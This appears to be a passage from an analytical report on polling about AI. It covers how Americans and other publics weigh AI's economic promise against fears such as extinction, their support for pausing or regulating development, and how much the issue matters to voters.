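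Someone who expects AI to raise GDP sharply but eliminate jobs might tell a pollster that it would be bad for the economy. But many people doubt that AI will even raise productivity. In June 2025, 32% of Americans told YouGov that AI would make workers less productive, and 27% said more productive. Company leaders promise explosive growth, but the public in the study by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 2.8% a year in the late 2040s.

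Most polls also find more pessimism than optimism about AI's effect on society. In a poll for The Economist from 6 to 9 March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected the effects to be mostly or entirely negative, 16% mostly or entirely positive, and 27% an equal mixture. The figures for the economy were similar. People who use AI regularly are again more optimistic. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least once a week thought it would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. If the 2023 pattern still holds, the people who use AI most are both the most hopeful about it and the most afraid of it.

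### People who hold both views

Separate percentages for hope and fear can show that some people feel both. In Stanford's index, 59% of people globally think AI products and services do more good than harm, and 52% say these products and services make them nervous. The two shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people must hold both views.

The same arithmetic applies to Quinnipiac's September poll. In that poll, 34% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, but only 27% said they were not concerned about human survival or gave no answer. At least 7% must therefore have held that favorable view and also worried that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. That is a fifth of the people with a favorable view, and the true share is probably much larger, because this minimum assumes that everyone in that 27% also had a favorable view.

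In the Wisconsin survey, 64.4% thought AI would make it "too difficult to say what is human and what is not", so at least 30% of respondents must have believed both this and that AI would take humanity past its current limits. Pew measured mixed feelings more directly and found that 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited. But a person who hardly cares about AI either way would also have to choose "equally", so Pew's figure may overstate how many people are torn.

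Mixed views are therefore common, but these polls can't show how many people hold the pair of beliefs that company leaders express. Someone who likes using a chatbot and fears for humanity may not expect AI to make the world ten times richer. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about very large economic gains and about extinction, then publish how many said yes to both.

### What people would give up for safety

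The polls that come closest to posing a trade-off set safety against speed or innovation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked respondents to choose between safety and innovation as their priority for AI. Safety was the choice of 76%, and innovation of 12%. Even among Republicans, the split was 73% to 18%. However, "safety" is an easy word to support, and the pollsters did not tell these voters what they might lose by choosing it.

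Support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for slower development, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Politico asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Pausing got 48% and continuing got 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do. Only 30% of people wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

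Many people who support a pause when the alternative is full speed ahead therefore seem to want something milder. CBS News likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, and nearly three quarters of the campaign group's own respondents supported slow and heavily regulated development.

In its second 2023 poll, YouGov tested whether hearing about the benefits would change people's minds. It randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

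- The first group heard no arguments, and 57% supported the pause.
- The second heard that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of AI's "profound risks", and 61% supported it.
- The third also heard critics' claim that AI research could create "enormous social and economic benefits", and 60% supported it.

With about 330 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of several points. It is also an undemanding test of the trade-off, because a six-month delay would take away very little of any enormous benefit. Still, it is the only experiment among these polls that presents the economic promise alongside the warning, and it showed no visible effect from the promise.

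None of these polls measured how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for economic growth. Politico's question comes closest, but it doesn't specify the size of the risk or the benefits, so someone who thinks the risk is tiny and someone willing to run a large one could give the same answer. In the Wisconsin survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". They said only that some benefit might be large enough, without saying which benefit or at what risk.

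A pollster could ask people directly whether they would accept a one-time chance that everybody dies in exchange for incomes that double every seven years instead of every 35. Some people would be told that the chance is 0.1%, and others 1%, 5% or 10%. Economists could then compare the risk at which support fell below half with Jones's cutoffs. A similar question about longer lives would test Olle Haggstrom's guess that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk. People find small probabilities difficult, so the answers would be rough, but they would be the first direct evidence of how much risk people would accept. Economists have so far had to infer this from what people pay for safer jobs and cars.

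### How much the issue matters to voters

AI had low salience in The Argument's poll, meaning that few voters ranked it as important compared with other issues. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters ranked AI that highly without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. The comparison is approximate because the published numbers are rounded, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

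The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who can choose only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because they affect her this month, and still care a good deal about AI. She may also think no politician could do anything about AI. Or the belief may be a shallow one that she would not have expressed if nobody had asked. A voter whose main worry about AI is losing her job might name the economy instead, which would make AI look less important to her than it is.

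Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion could change quickly once people feel AI's effects themselves. He compares AI with abortion, where polls barely indicated how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans before it happened. The poll offers some support for his view, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue.

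Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll from the following October by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to treat economic growth as highly important, so at least three in ten must have wanted both growth and human control. Competition with China, the main argument for racing ahead, ranked last of the six goals the poll asked about, with a little under half calling it highly important.

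In the same week, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

These answers don't show whether AI had risen above 6% as a top issue, because people can call any number of goals very important, as they did in the October poll. To measure a change in salience, a pollster would have to make voters choose between AI and other issues again, as The Argument did in the summer. None of the autumn polls described here did that. Data centers featured in several major races before the November elections, which suggests that AI was becoming a bigger political subject, although voters who object to data centers may be thinking about their electricity bills.

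Neither party had much of an advantage on AI, though polls differ on how many voters prefer one. In March, NBC News found that 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, while 33% said neither party could handle it well and 24% saw little difference. A month later, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of 1,001 registered voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Most voters in the NBC poll chose neither party, while almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party. Public opinion can hardly have become so partisan in a few weeks.
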